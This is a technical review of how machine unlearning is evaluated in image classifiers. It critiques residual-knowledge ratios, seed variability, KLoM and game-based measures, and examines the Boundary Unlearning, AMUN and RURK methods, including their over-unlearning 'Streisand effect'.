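(ε, δ)-unlearning doesn't guarantee that a particular unlearned model and a particular re-trained model will agree on an image near a forgotten example. It limits how much the frequency of each label over many training runs can differ between unlearning and re-training. Even two models drawn from the same distribution can label the image differently.

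Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, had already worked this out for classifiers with two labels. If a training procedure gives an input one of the labels with probability p, two independent runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.4, this gives the 48% in the earlier example of perfect unlearning. Hsiang Hsu co-wrote both papers, so it is odd that the 2025 paper claims models can't disagree when ε and δ are zero.

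Kulynych and colleagues also found that stronger privacy can increase disagreement. One way to make logistic regression private is to train it normally and then add random noise to its weights. Suppose an input, scaled to length 1, gets a score of 0.5 from the original model. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the label stays the same with probability Φ(0.5/0.25), or 97.7%, and two independent noisy models disagree about 4% of the time. Reducing ε to a quarter of its value, with δ unchanged, requires a standard deviation four times as large. The label then stays the same only 69% of the time, and the models disagree about 43% of the time. If an unlearning method relies on noise, strengthening its guarantee might also increase disagreement between models.

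None of this means that forgotten examples have left a trace. The definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning is symmetric between the two models, so it gives no reason to expect the unlearned model to be the correct one when they disagree. The proof of Proposition 2 also does not depend on x being a forgotten picture, so even if it were valid, it would apply equally to pictures in the retain set or the test set.

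(ε, δ)-unlearning limits residual knowledge. A randomly drawn re-trained model can serve as the reference for comparison with both an unlearned model and a second re-trained model. Once the reference is fixed, whether the residual knowledge ratio for a picture is above 1 depends only on the other model, so the inequalities in the definition apply. If the ratio is above 1 in 20% of comparisons between two re-trained models, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 it can be above 1 in at most 1.105 × 0.20 + 0.01, or about 23%, of comparisons between an unlearned and a re-trained model. It must also be above 1 in at least 17% of them, but only because two re-trained models already differ this way in 20% of comparisons.

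## What a comparison with one re-trained model can show

Two models trained on the same data with different random seeds classify some pictures differently, so a ratio above 1 could come from chance rather than a trace of the forgotten picture. To tell which, we would need to know how much re-trained models differ from each other on noisy copies, which Hsu and colleagues don't report.

### A second re-trained model as the control

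Hsu and colleagues leave the re-trained model out of their plots because its ratio is exactly 1 at every noise level. But this ratio divides the model's count by itself, so it would be 1 for any model. A more informative control would replace the unlearned model with a second re-trained model, trained on the same retain set with a different random seed. Neither re-trained model would have trained on the forget set, so any ratio other than 1 would be due to chance.

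The paper's results for small CIFAR-5 allow a rough version of this control. The re-trained model in the noise tables misclassified 13 of the 100 forgotten pictures, while the average over three re-training trials was 8.33 (standard deviation 3.30). If that model is one of the three, the other two must have misclassified 6 each, because no other whole numbers give that average and spread. The tangent-kernel method misclassified 7 in every trial. Dividing the success rates on unaltered pictures gives the following ratios.

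| Model being tested | Reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent-kernel method (7 errors) | Re-trained model with 13 errors | 93/87 = 1.07 |
| Tangent-kernel method (7 errors) | Re-trained model with 6 errors | 93/94 = 0.99 |
| Re-trained model with 6 errors | Re-trained model with 13 errors | 94/87 = 1.08 |

The tangent-kernel method was the paper's main example of residual knowledge that other measures miss. But on unaltered pictures, one of the other re-trained models would have had a slightly higher ratio than the method, and the method's ratio would have been below 1 with a different re-trained model as the reference. Strong noise raised the method's overall ratio to 1.15, but the other two re-trained models might also have coped with noise better than the reference did.

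The CIFAR-10 averages are much more reliable, because chance differences largely cancel out over 2,000 pictures. The re-trained models' forget-set error had a standard deviation of only 0.61 points. The errors of plain fine-tuning and CF-k differed from theirs by about 15 times that much, which another random seed could hardly explain.

The share of pictures with a ratio above 1 is harder to interpret. If two models come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to do better on a given picture, so the expected share can be anything from 0 to 50%, depending on how often they tie. The highest published shares were 9.3% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on small CIFAR-5. Without the share for two re-trained models, nobody can tell how much of either figure is due to traces of the forgotten pictures.

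### How much training runs differ on one picture

Earlier research suggests that the differences are not negligible. Snapp and Shamir (2021), in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, found that networks with the same design, settings and training data, even very simple ones, can give different predictions on individual examples they haven't seen. A forgotten picture is one such example for a re-trained model.

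*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) measured these differences, known as *churn*, in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Churn occurred even among correctly classified pictures, but was higher among misclassified ones. Noise causes more errors, so churn is probably higher on noisy copies than on the original pictures.

*Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) lists data sampling and parallel computation on several processors as causes of churn, in addition to starting weights and batch order. It proposes comparing the distributions of confidence from many training runs.

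*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) defines the variability of a decision boundary as

E[ 1(f(x) ≠ f′(x)) ],

where f and f′ come from two independent training runs and the average is over both runs and inputs. This is the expected disagreement between two models. Computed for re-trained models on noisy copies of forgotten pictures, it would supply the missing baseline for disagreement.

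There is some evidence that one run may be enough for other purposes. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports how far each picture of a handwritten digit had to move to change its label, in networks trained with five seeds. The distance varied less between seeds for one picture than between pictures for one seed, so the paper treats one seed per CIFAR-10 model as representative. That seems reasonable for describing typical distances. For residual knowledge, though, the variation between seeds has to be small compared with the effect of training on the picture, and that effect may be tiny.

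Making additional noisy copies would give a more precise measurement of the difference between one unlearned model and one re-trained model, but it wouldn't show how a different pair would behave. In the same work, ten repeated random samplings, each averaging 100 distances, already gave a mean of 0.0933 with a standard deviation of only 0.0007.

### Why average ratios lean above 1

The average ratio tends to be above 1 even with perfect forgetting. Suppose each re-trained model labels either 50 or 100 of the 100 copies correctly, with equal probability, and unlearned models follow the same distribution. An independently drawn pair of one unlearned and one re-trained model then has four equally likely outcomes.

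| Unlearned model correct | Re-trained model correct | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | +50 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.5 | −50 |
| **Average** | | **1.125** | **0** |

The two unequal outcomes have the same counts swapped, but a ratio of 2 is further above 1 than 0.5 is below it. In general, if M and A are the two counts, the average ratio is E[M] × E[1/A]. Whenever A varies, E[1/A] is larger than 1/E[A], so the average ratio is above 1 if M and A have the same average. The bias grows quickly when the re-trained model sometimes does very badly. If the possible counts are 10 and 100, the average ratio is about 3.03.

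Averaging over many forgotten pictures doesn't remove this bias, because each picture's expected ratio is already too high. Dividing one model's total count by the other's largely avoids the bias, because the total for a large forget set varies much less.

Hsu and colleagues may have plotted ratios of totals, although their definition averages the separate ratios. Without noise, the average of the separate ratios can't exceed 1. Yet the ImageNet-100 plot for plain fine-tuning starts at zero noise, and its ratio axis is labeled only at 1.060 and 1.065. These values are close to 1.07, the ratio of the two overall success rates. If they did plot ratios of totals, their curves are less biased than the definition would make them, but the curves measure something slightly different.

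### When the re-trained model gets every copy wrong

The ratio is undefined when its denominator is zero, and the published tables suggest that this happened fairly often. Let b be the number of pictures that only the unlearned model labels correctly, c the number that only the re-trained model does, and w the number to which both give wrong but different labels. Then

b − c = re-trained errors − unlearned errors, and

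b + c + w = disagreements.

For the tangent-kernel method on the 100 unaltered pictures, the errors were 13 and 7, and the models disagreed on 9, so b − c = 6 and b + c + w = 9. The first equation means b is at least 6. Adding the two gives 2b + w = 15, so b is at most 7. The ratio for these six or seven pictures is 100/0, but in the table, the share of pictures with ratios above 1 is 0%.

For noisy gradient descent on CIFAR-10, b was at least 4.8% of the forgotten pictures. The same equations also give an upper limit. In percentages, b − c = −3.4 and b + c + w = 18.4. Adding these gives 2b + w = 15, so b is at most 7.5%, or 150 of the 2,000 pictures.

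These limits assume that the error and disagreement tables describe the same models, which they probably do, but some rows seem to be mislabeled. On small CIFAR-5, the published averages and spreads imply that Fisher unlearning made 12, 12 and 14 errors in its three trials, while the repair method RURK made 4, 4 and 9. The noise table lists 9 errors for Fisher unlearning and 14 for RURK, which fits only if the labels are swapped. On CIFAR-10, the rows for noisy gradient descent and RURK also fit the averages much better when swapped.

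With that correction, noisy gradient descent had an error of 11.1% and disagreed with the re-trained model on 15.15% of the unaltered pictures, so b lies between about 4.1% and 7.1%. The correction matters more under strong noise, where it lowers the share of the noisiest copies that noisy gradient descent mislabeled from 91% to 62% and raises the overall ratio from 0.12 to 0.52. The corrected figures fit the paper's statement that RURK suppresses residual knowledge more strongly than noisy gradient descent. However, the appendix discusses RURK's results as labeled in the tables, so the swap is an inference.

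Adding a small constant to both counts would avoid dividing by zero, but the average ratio would then depend mainly on the arbitrary choice of constant. If the counts are 100 and 0 out of 100, adding 1 to each gives a ratio of 101, while adding 0.1 gives 1,001. The difference in success rates is 100 percentage points in this example, which is the largest it can be.

In class unlearning, the ratio is undefined for every forgotten picture if the re-trained model never saw the class. Hsu and colleagues still plot ratios for class unlearning on small CIFAR-5. Their re-trained model misclassified every unaltered airplane, but it had earlier been trained on CIFAR-10, so it might have recognised a few noisy copies. Even then, the denominators would have been too small for the ratios to mean much.

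Differences work well in this setting because the re-trained model's success rate is zero, and a ratio would require dividing by it. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the difference equals the unlearned model's success rate, which separates the methods: 99.91 percentage points for plain fine-tuning, 79.16 for noisy gradient descent, 6.40 for gradient ascent and 0 for EU-k.

### A reference that may have seen the forgotten pictures

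The earlier training on CIFAR-10 also weakens the sample unlearning results on small CIFAR-5. Hsu and colleagues state that the original and re-trained models started without pre-trained weights, but they describe the earlier training in the appendix. Starting from the network trained on CIFAR-10, they trained for 25 passes on small CIFAR-5 to get the original model and for 100 passes on the retain set to get the re-trained model.

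Hsu and colleagues held out 20% of each CIFAR-10 class for validation. If they chose the small set at random and used the other 80% for the first stage, about 80 of the 100 forgotten airplanes would have been in the first-stage data. Re-training would then have removed only the second exposure to those pictures, and the re-trained model might have kept traces of the first.

This would probably make residual knowledge look smaller, since a reference trained on the forgotten pictures should classify more of their noisy copies correctly. The difference between 25 and 100 passes could also change the decision boundary for reasons unrelated to forgetting. So it is hard to say how far the ratios on small CIFAR-5 are from those a clean reference would give. The CIFAR-10 experiment doesn't have this problem.

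### Comparing distributions instead of single models

Some evaluations avoid relying on one re-trained model. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, introduced a measure called *KLoM*, short for KL divergence of margins. The margin describes how strongly a model favours the correct label over the others. KLoM compares the margins of two groups of models in four steps:

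1. Train 100 models without the forget set.
2. Train 100 models on all the data, then unlearn the forget set from each.
3. For one picture, record the margin of every model.
4. Sort each group's margins into 20 bins and compare the two histograms.

The comparison uses the KL divergence, Σ P · ln(P/Q), where P is the share of re-trained models in each bin and Q is the share of unlearned models. Suppose the re-trained models divide evenly between two bins, while 80% of the unlearned models fall in the first and 20% in the second. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. Identical histograms give zero. Georgiev and colleagues replace empty bins with a share of 0.00001 to avoid dividing by zero, which caps the score at around 12.

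They calculate KLoM for pictures in the forget set, the retain set and a validation set that no model trained on. They also report the 95th percentile, because the average can be good even when a few pictures have large errors. They score full re-training as if it were another unlearning method, which provides the control that the noise test lacked. Several earlier methods often scored worse overall than the original model left unchanged.

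KLoM also penalises a method that damages the model, because it compares the unlearned models directly with re-trained ones. U-LiRA, the membership attack adapted to unlearning, can miss such damage. Georgiev and colleagues describe an unlearning method that gives every picture a margin of 7. U-LiRA would score close to 50% against it, as if forgetting were perfect. In their experiments, gradient ascent could also get close to 50% by letting validation accuracy fall by 20%. KLoM needs only about 100 unlearning runs, compared with about 2,000 for U-LiRA.

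The bins may be too coarse. Georgiev and colleagues limit margins to between −100 and 100, so if the 20 bins have equal widths, each covers 10 units. The margins of two groups of models could differ noticeably and still fall in the same bin. They also tested only unaltered pictures. For the noise test, one could replace the margin with the number of noisy copies each model labels correctly.

Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, used a game from cryptography instead. An attacker receives an unlearned model and pictures from either the forget set or an equally large test set, and has to guess which set the pictures came from. The attacker's *advantage* is the difference between the two sets in how often it answers "forgotten".

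Even for a re-trained model, the attacker's advantage on one split can be above zero because one set happens to contain clearer pictures. Tu and colleagues remove this bias by swapping the two sets, repeating the whole procedure and averaging the results. Suppose the attacker answers "forgotten" for 60% of the pictures in set F and 50% of those in set T, although the model has seen neither set. Its advantage is 10 points when F is the forget set and −10 when T is, so the average is zero. They prove that the average is zero for any attacker when the models are re-trained. They warn that simply subtracting the re-trained model's score can give misleading results.

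Tu and colleagues define their quality score as 1 minus the largest advantage that any attacker achieves. On CIFAR-10, without privacy protection during training, re-training scored 0.993, SSD 0.888 and no unlearning at all 0.587. A score of 0.587 is surprisingly high for a model that hasn't forgotten anything, and they attribute it partly to the weakness of existing attacks. A high score may therefore only mean that none of the attacks worked well.

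They also proved a lower bound on quality for methods that satisfy (ε, δ)-unlearning:

quality ≥ (4 − 4δ)/(e^ε + 1) − 1.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.88. But the experiments with private training used ε values of 50, 150 and 600, for which the bound is about −1 and guarantees nothing. Scores fell as ε rose, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't test the bound.

### A sounder version of the noise test

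A better noise test would use many unlearned models and many re-trained ones, and would include pictures that no model trained on. For each forgotten picture, researchers would subtract the re-trained models' average success rate from the unlearned models' average. They would then do the same for test pictures of the same class.

Suppose the unlearned models label 80% of noisy copies of forgotten airplanes correctly and the re-trained models label 70%. For unseen airplanes, the figures are 76% and 71%. The unlearned models lead by 10 points on the forgotten pictures and by 5 on the unseen ones, so only the extra 5 points suggest a trace of the forget set. The other 5 could arise because the unlearned models are more resistant to noise in general.

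The unseen pictures have to be similar to the forgotten ones. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, found that unlearning by gradient ascent or random labels also changes predictions on nearby retained and test pictures. After they removed the digit 9 from a handwriting classifier, accuracy fell furthest below that of a re-trained model on the digits most similar to 9. In a linear model, they proved that the extra loss on another example is roughly proportional to the square of its overlap with the forgotten one, so an overlap of 0.9 would add about nine times as much loss as an overlap of 0.3. If the unseen pictures were chosen without regard to similarity, a general side effect could therefore look specific to the forget set.

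The number of models matters more than the number of copies. If the success rate on one picture has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across training runs, as in the example with counts of 50 and 100, the difference between one model of each kind has a standard error of about 35 points. The standard error falls to about 8 points with 20 models of each kind and about 3.5 with 100. Kulynych and colleagues give a bound for choosing how many re-trainings are needed to measure such variation to a desired accuracy.

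This measures an unlearning method rather than a single model. Georgiev and colleagues cite an argument by Thudi and colleagues that, because training is random, approximate unlearning can be judged only for the algorithm as a whole. But a company usually releases one unlearned model, and its customers may care only about that one. Comparing it with 99 re-trained models would at least show whether it is unusual. If it comes from the same distribution as they do, the chance that it correctly labels more of a given picture's noisy copies than any of them does is at most 1%.

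Across 2,000 pictures, up to 20 such results would be expected by chance. They could all occur in the same model if it happens to resist noise well, so the total needs a control too. Researchers could substitute each re-trained model for the unlearned one and count how many such results it produces. A far higher count for the unlearned model than for any re-trained model would be much stronger evidence than a share of ratios above 1.

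Training 100 original and 100 re-trained CIFAR-10 models for such a test would take 27,400 passes through the data, at 137 per model, before any unlearning. Tu and colleagues found that their game ranked methods in the same order on smaller data sets, so using those could reduce the compute needed. That may not work for the noise test, since some methods had ratios above 1 on small CIFAR-5 and below 1 on CIFAR-10.

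## 2023 to 2025: changing the boundary around forgotten examples

The noise test checks the decision boundary around forgotten pictures for traces of them. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers published several unlearning methods that deliberately change this part of the boundary. Boundary unlearning removes a whole class, AMUN works on individual pictures, and Hsu and colleagues designed RURK to suppress residual knowledge. On CIFAR-10, RURK weakens the trace, but it also makes the model far worse than a re-trained one at recognising noisy copies of the forgotten pictures.

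### Moving the boundary of a whole class

In *Boundary Unlearning*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) plotted how a model re-trained without one class arranges pictures of that class. The pictures scattered among the other classes, mostly at the edges of their clusters, where a classifier's predictions are uncertain. Chen and colleagues then tried to produce the same pattern without re-training.

The main method, Boundary Shrink, takes one large FGSM step from each forgotten picture and records the label the original model gives the altered picture. If the model labels an altered airplane "bird", the method relabels the unaltered airplane "bird" and trains the original model on it. A faster method, Boundary Expanding, adds an eleventh output to a ten-class network, trains the network to assign every airplane to it, and then deletes that output. The network then assigns each airplane to the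 remaining class with the highest score.

On CIFAR-10, the original model correctly labeled 99.92% of the forgotten class's training images. Boundary Shrink reduced this to 5.94% and Boundary Expanding to 8.96%, compared with 0% for a re-trained model. Test accuracy on the other nine classes was 83.13% for Boundary Shrink, 81.07% for Boundary Expanding and 85.74% for the re-trained model. Boundary Shrink was 4.8 times as fast as re-training, and Boundary Expanding was 29.7 times as fast. The 17-fold speed-up in the abstract appears to be the average of the two.

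*Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025) builds on this work with a method that requires the model to misclassify the forget set. This requirement makes sense only for class unlearning, and the paper acknowledges that it differs from the standard definition of unlearning.

Even when a whole class is forgotten, misclassifying its pictures isn't enough to match a re-trained model. Suppose a model re-trained without airplanes gives one a 60% probability of being a bird and 30% of being a ship. An unlearned model that reverses those probabilities also misclassifies the airplane, but it behaves differently. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that existing class unlearning methods have this weakness because they account only for the probability of the forgotten class. An attack that uses the probabilities of similar classes can therefore detect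 the forgotten pictures.

### AMUN: training on the model's own mistakes

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *AMUN*, wanted to lower a model's confidence on individual forgotten pictures without forcing it to mislabel them. Their method, short for Adversarial Machine UNlearning, has four steps:

1. Run a 50-step PGD attack on the original model to look for a mislabeled copy of the forgotten picture within a small ℓ2 distance.
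2. If the attack fails, double the radius and try again.
3. Keep the first copy that the model mislabels, together with the wrong label the model gave it.
4. Fine-tune the model on these copies with their wrong labels, along with the forgotten pictures and the retain set, both with their correct labels.

If the search starts at a radius of 0.1 and the attack needs at least 0.3, the attack fails at 0.1 and 0.2 and succeeds at 0.4. The copy may therefore lie farther away than necessary, but unless the first attempt succeeds, the final radius is less than twice the smallest one that would have worked.

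Training on these wrongly labeled copies does little damage to the classifier because it already gives them those labels, so the training mostly raises its confidence in existing predictions. The difficulty arises only near the forgotten picture, where the network has to classify one point as "airplane" and another point very close to it as "ship". To fit both, it has to adjust the boundary between them, and its confidence in "airplane" falls. The change stays mostly local because the two pictures are much closer to each other than to any other training picture.

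Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing parts of the new training data. They tried the adversarial copies with random wrong labels, random points at the same distance with the adversarial labels, and the unaltered pictures with wrong labels. All three harmed test accuracy more than AMUN's own examples did, especially without the retain set. When they fine-tuned on the adversarial copies alone, the model kept most of its accuracy even though every label was wrong. Boundary Shrink also finds its labels by crossing the boundary, but attaches them to the unaltered pictures, which contradicts what the model has learned.

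The table shows the results of unlearning a random tenth of CIFAR-10's training pictures from a ResNet-18. SalUn, the best earlier method in the comparison, trains on random wrong labels but changes only the weights that matter most to the forget set. RMIA is a strong membership inference attack, and its AUC measures how well it separates forgotten pictures from test pictures. The average gap is how far a method's results are from re-training's, averaged over RMIA's AUC and the accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets.

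| Model | Accuracy on forget set | Test accuracy | RMIA AUC | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-trained | 94.49% | 94.33% | 50.00% | 0 |
| AMUN | 95.45% | 93.45% | 50.18% | 0.62 |
| SalUn | 96.25% | 93.06% | 50.88% | 1.44 |
| Boundary Shrink | 99.14% | 93.04% | 57.85% | 3.48 |
| AMUN, without the retain set | 94.28% | 91.67% | 52.24% | 1.94 |
| SalUn, without the retain set | 100.00% | 94.47% | 61.09% | 4.11 |

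These are good results, and each figure comes from 27 runs with different starting models and forget sets. When the forget set was half of the training data, AMUN's gap was only 0.33. The comparison puts Boundary Shrink at a disadvantage, though, because Chen and colleagues designed it to forget whole classes.

RMIA also had limited power here. Its AUC was only 64.17% even when it compared test pictures with pictures the re-trained model had trained on. An AUC of 52.24% is therefore about a sixth of the way from 50%, which is guessing, to 64.17%. A score near 50% can't rule out a trace that RMIA is too weak to find. The tests used only unaltered pictures, and Hsu and colleagues didn't include AMUN among their eleven methods, so neither paper gives AMUN's residual knowledge ratio.

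### What AMUN's bound guarantees

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also proved a bound for forgetting one picture x with label y. Let x′ be its adversarial copy, y′ the copy's wrong label, and δ the distance between x and x′. The original model has weights θₒ, the re-trained model θᵤ, and the unlearned model θ′ after one step of fine-tuning. Then

‖θ′ − θᵤ‖² ≤ ‖θₒ − θᵤ‖² + (2/β)(Lδ − C), where

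C = ℓₒ(x′, y) + ℓ′(x′, y′) − ℓᵤ(x, y) − ℓᵤ(x′, y′).

Each ℓ is the loss of the model that has the same mark. L limits how fast the loss can change as the image changes, and β limits how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. If Lδ is smaller than C, the step brings the weights closer to those of the re-trained model. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conclude that AMUN should work better with closer adversarial copies, smoother models, and copies that also fool the re-trained model.

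The advice about distance doesn't really follow from the theorem. The proof assumes that the original model has practically zero loss on x, so its loss at x′ can't exceed Lδ, and Lδ − ℓₒ(x′, y) is never negative. Those two terms stand in for −ℓ′(x, y), which is never positive because losses aren't negative. Dropping it instead gives a tighter bound that doesn't contain δ:

‖θ′ − θᵤ‖² ≤ ‖θₒ − θᵤ‖² + (2/β)[ℓᵤ(x, y) + ℓᵤ(x′, y′) − ℓ′(x′, y′)].

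This guarantees progress only if the re-trained model gives the wrong label at x′ a higher probability than the unlearned model does, although the unlearned model has just trained on that label. Suppose the unlearned model gives "ship" a probability of 60% at x′, a loss of 0.51. The re-trained model gives "airplane" 95% at x, a loss of 0.05, and "ship" 40% at x′, a loss of 0.92. The bracket is then 0.05 + 0.92 − 0.51 = 0.46, so under the bound the weights can move further from those of the re-trained model. If the re-trained model instead gave "ship" 70% at x′, the bracket would be about −0.10 and the step would help.

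The theorem also requires a loss that is convex in the weights, and deep networks don't have one. The experiments are better evidence for keeping the copies close. A faster attack based on FGSM usually found more distant copies, and the average gap rose from 0.62 to 0.92 for a tenth of the data and from 0.33 to 1.81 for half of it.

### RURK: penalising correct answers on noisy copies

Hsu and colleagues designed RURK to lower the numerator of the residual knowledge ratio, the unlearned model's success rate on changed copies. It fine-tunes the original model with the loss

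L = L_retain − λ · L_perturbed.

L_retain is the average loss on the retain set. L_perturbed is the average loss on changed copies of the forgotten pictures that the model still labels correctly. Training lowers L, which keeps the model accurate on the retain set while making it less accurate on those copies.

The published algorithm adds a term for the unaltered forgotten pictures:

L = L_retain − λ_f · L_forget − λ_a · L_perturbed.

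It makes two passes through the data, and for each batch it computes the three losses, combines them and adjusts the weights. Searching for copies that the model still classifies correctly would take many extra calculations, so in the main experiments Hsu and colleagues draw a single noisy copy of each forgotten picture, with τ = 0.03, and use it whether or not the model labels it correctly. This takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

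Lowering the probability of "airplane" on a noisy copy always improves L, so L sets no limit on forgetting. At a probability of 1%, the loss on that copy is 4.6, and at 0.01% it is 9.2. Only the small values of λ, the short training and a limit on the size of each update restrict how far the probability falls. AMUN normally counteracts forgetting by continuing to train on the forgotten picture with its correct label.

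On CIFAR-10, λ_f is 0.03 and λ_a is 0.00045, so raising the loss on the unaltered pictures lowers L about 67 times as much as raising the loss on the noisy copies by the same amount. This makes RURK look a lot like NegGrad+, which also raises the loss on unaltered forgotten pictures, but with a weight of 0.001 and for one pass instead of two.

Hsu and colleagues found that NegGrad+ had more residual knowledge than RURK and took this as evidence that the noisy copies help. But RURK also gives the unaltered pictures a weight thirty times larger, which could explain the difference. Running RURK on CIFAR-10 with λ_a set to zero would separate the two explanations, but they tested RURK's settings only on small CIFAR-5, where λ_f and λ_a are both 0.03.

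### RURK's results and settings

RURK has the smallest average gap on CIFAR-10 at 2.65 points, but NegGrad+ is close behind at 2.71. The 0.06-point lead means very little, because RURK's forget-set error alone had a standard deviation of 2.17 points over three trials. The two methods differ more in relearning time, and neither is close to the re-trained model. The re-trained model needed about 17 passes to relearn the forget set, while NegGrad+ needed one and RURK still had not relearned it after 30.

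On ImageNet-100, RURK misclassified 11.62% of the forgotten pictures, and the re-trained model misclassified 12.62%. The other methods' error rates were much further from the re-trained model's, although RURK's test accuracy was 6.75 points higher than the re-trained model's.

Hsu and colleagues varied the noise size used in training on small CIFAR-5.

| τ in training | Forget-set error | Test accuracy | Average gap |
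|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00% | 95.10% | 5.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.00% | 94.63% | 4.97 |
| 0.02 | 2.33% | 94.27% | 2.90 |
| 0.03 | 5.67% | 93.83% | 2.60 |
| 0.04 | 13.33% | 92.37% | 5.03 |
| 0.10 | 29.67% | 87.80% | 14.60 |
| Re-trained model | 8.33% | 94.80% | 0 |

Noise matters, since RURK without it left the forget-set error at zero. The best noise setting lies in a narrow range, and the results are even more sensitive to λ. Raising λ from 0.03 to 0.10 increased the forget-set error from 5.67% to 76.67%. The number of noisy copies per picture made almost no difference. Copies from an FGSM attack gave a gap of 1.64, better than the 2.60 from the noise shortcut.

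All of these comparisons measure closeness to a re-trained model, but a developer who had such a model would use it. Without it, the developer can't use the average gap to choose between τ = 0.03 and τ = 0.04. It might be possible to tune RURK with unseen airplanes instead, stopping when the model is equally accurate on noisy copies of forgotten and unseen airplanes, as a re-trained model should be.

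In class unlearning, EU-k, a much simpler method that retrains only the last layers, does better than RURK. Its average gap was 0.84 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.70 for RURK, and 2.29 on small CIFAR-5, compared with 4.52. EU-k misclassified every forgotten picture, as a re-trained network does, while RURK classified 4.48% of them correctly on CIFAR-10 and 12.83% on small CIFAR-5. Hsu and colleagues compare the task to adapting a trained network to a new set of classes, which retraining the last layers does well. They report that RURK suppressed residual knowledge better than EU-k on small CIFAR-5, but residual knowledge is a ratio, and its denominator here is a success rate close to zero.

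### Does RURK remove the trace or reverse it?

On CIFAR-10, RURK does more than remove the trace. Removing the trace alone would bring the unlearned model's error on noisy copies to the re-trained model's level, but RURK pushes it far past that. The rows for RURK and noisy gradient descent may be swapped in the published noise tables, so the next table gives RURK's error both as published and with the rows swapped.

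| Noise size τ | Error, original model | Error, re-trained model | Error, RURK as labeled | Error, RURK with rows swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 10.2% | 11.1% | 13.6% |
| 0.013 | 0.6% | 14.8% | 23.3% | 50.1% |
| 0.019 | 3.5% | 18.3% | 36.3% | 74.2% |
| 0.031 | 16.6% | 26.7% | 61.9% | 90.9% |

RURK is close to the re-trained model on unaltered pictures. At the strongest noise, even by the figures as labeled, it misclassifies 62% of the copies, while the re-trained model misclassifies 27%. RURK's error rate is thus 35 points above the re-trained model's, while that of the original model, which has forgotten nothing, is 10 points below it.

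After unlearning with RURK, the model also disagrees with the re-trained model more than the original model does, at every noise size. At the strongest noise, disagreement is 0.26 for the original model and 0.53 for RURK, or 0.80 with the rows swapped. With no noise, it is 0.10 for the original and 0.15 or 0.18 for RURK. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that RURK's disagreement grows with the noise and describe this as a trade-off that arises with many classes.

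Still, RURK somewhat weakened the trace it was designed to reduce. The error and disagreement figures put bounds on how many copies only one of the two compared models gets right. At the strongest noise, the original model is right and the re-trained model wrong on at least 10.1% of the copies, while RURK is right and the re-trained model wrong on at most 8.9%, or 7.9% with the rows swapped. But RURK also created a larger difference of the opposite kind, with the re-trained model right and RURK wrong on at least 35% of the copies.

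### Over-unlearning as a trace of its own

Hsu and colleagues consider a ratio below 1 tolerable, but an objection to this view predates their paper. In 2023, Chen and colleagues warned of a "Streisand effect", in which forgetting a picture too thoroughly draws attention to it. They credited the idea to Golatkar and colleagues' work from 2020.

Chen and colleagues therefore wanted a membership attack to succeed as often on the unlearned model as on a re-trained one, rather than as rarely as possible. Fisher unlearning brought the success rate down to 0%, which they described as a severe Streisand effect. Training on random labels also failed their test, because it made the model far less certain about the forgotten pictures than a re-trained model would be.

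AMUN shows the same problem to a small degree. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues applied it to a model trained to resist adversarial examples, RMIA's AUC fell to 47.18%, compared with 50.04% for re-training. An AUC below 50% means that the attack tends to rate forgotten pictures as less likely to be training data than pictures the model has never seen. An attacker could reverse every guess and reach an AUC of 52.82%. The AUC was similarly low, at 47.36%, when AMUN unlearned half of the data using adversarial copies taken from another model.

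RURK's weakness under noise could give an attacker a much stronger signal. Suppose the attacker makes noisy copies of many airplane pictures and flags each picture whose copies the model nearly always misclassifies. If there are equally many forgotten and unseen airplanes, and this flags 60% of the forgotten ones and 25% of the unseen ones, about 71% of the flagged pictures are forgotten ones. The attacker needs some other airplane pictures for comparison, but not a re-trained model.

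Whether the attack would work depends on how RURK classifies noisy copies of those other airplanes, and Hsu and colleagues don't report its errors on noisy copies of unseen pictures. RURK's test accuracy of 92.60% is close to re-training's 93.30%, but that covers only unaltered pictures. If RURK misclassifies all noisy airplanes equally often, an attacker can't use the errors to tell which ones it forgot, but the method has then made the classifier less reliable on noisy airplanes in general. Other unlearning methods are also known to reduce accuracy on pictures similar to the forgotten ones.

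Low ratios are therefore acceptable only to someone worried about the model recognising a forgotten picture. For someone who wants to hide that the picture was ever in the training data, a ratio of 0.5 can be worse than 1.1.

### The trade-off with formal guarantees

Hsu and colleagues also see a conflict between suppressing residual knowledge and proving that unlearning worked. Their argument uses Rényi unlearning, a relative of (ε, δ)-unlearning that measures the difference between the distributions of unlearned and re-trained models in another way. A guarantee with parameters α and ε converts into an ordinary one with the same δ as before and

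ε + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

in place of ε. For α = 10 and δ = 0.00001, a Rényi ε of 1 becomes about 2.3, and a Rényi ε of 2 becomes about 3.3.

In 2024, Eli Chien and colleagues proved such guarantees for noisy gradient descent. The guarantee is weaker (ε is larger) when the loss is less smooth or can change faster as the weights change. According to Hsu and colleagues, a larger τ makes RURK's loss less smooth and lets it change faster, so more protection against residual knowledge means a weaker guarantee.

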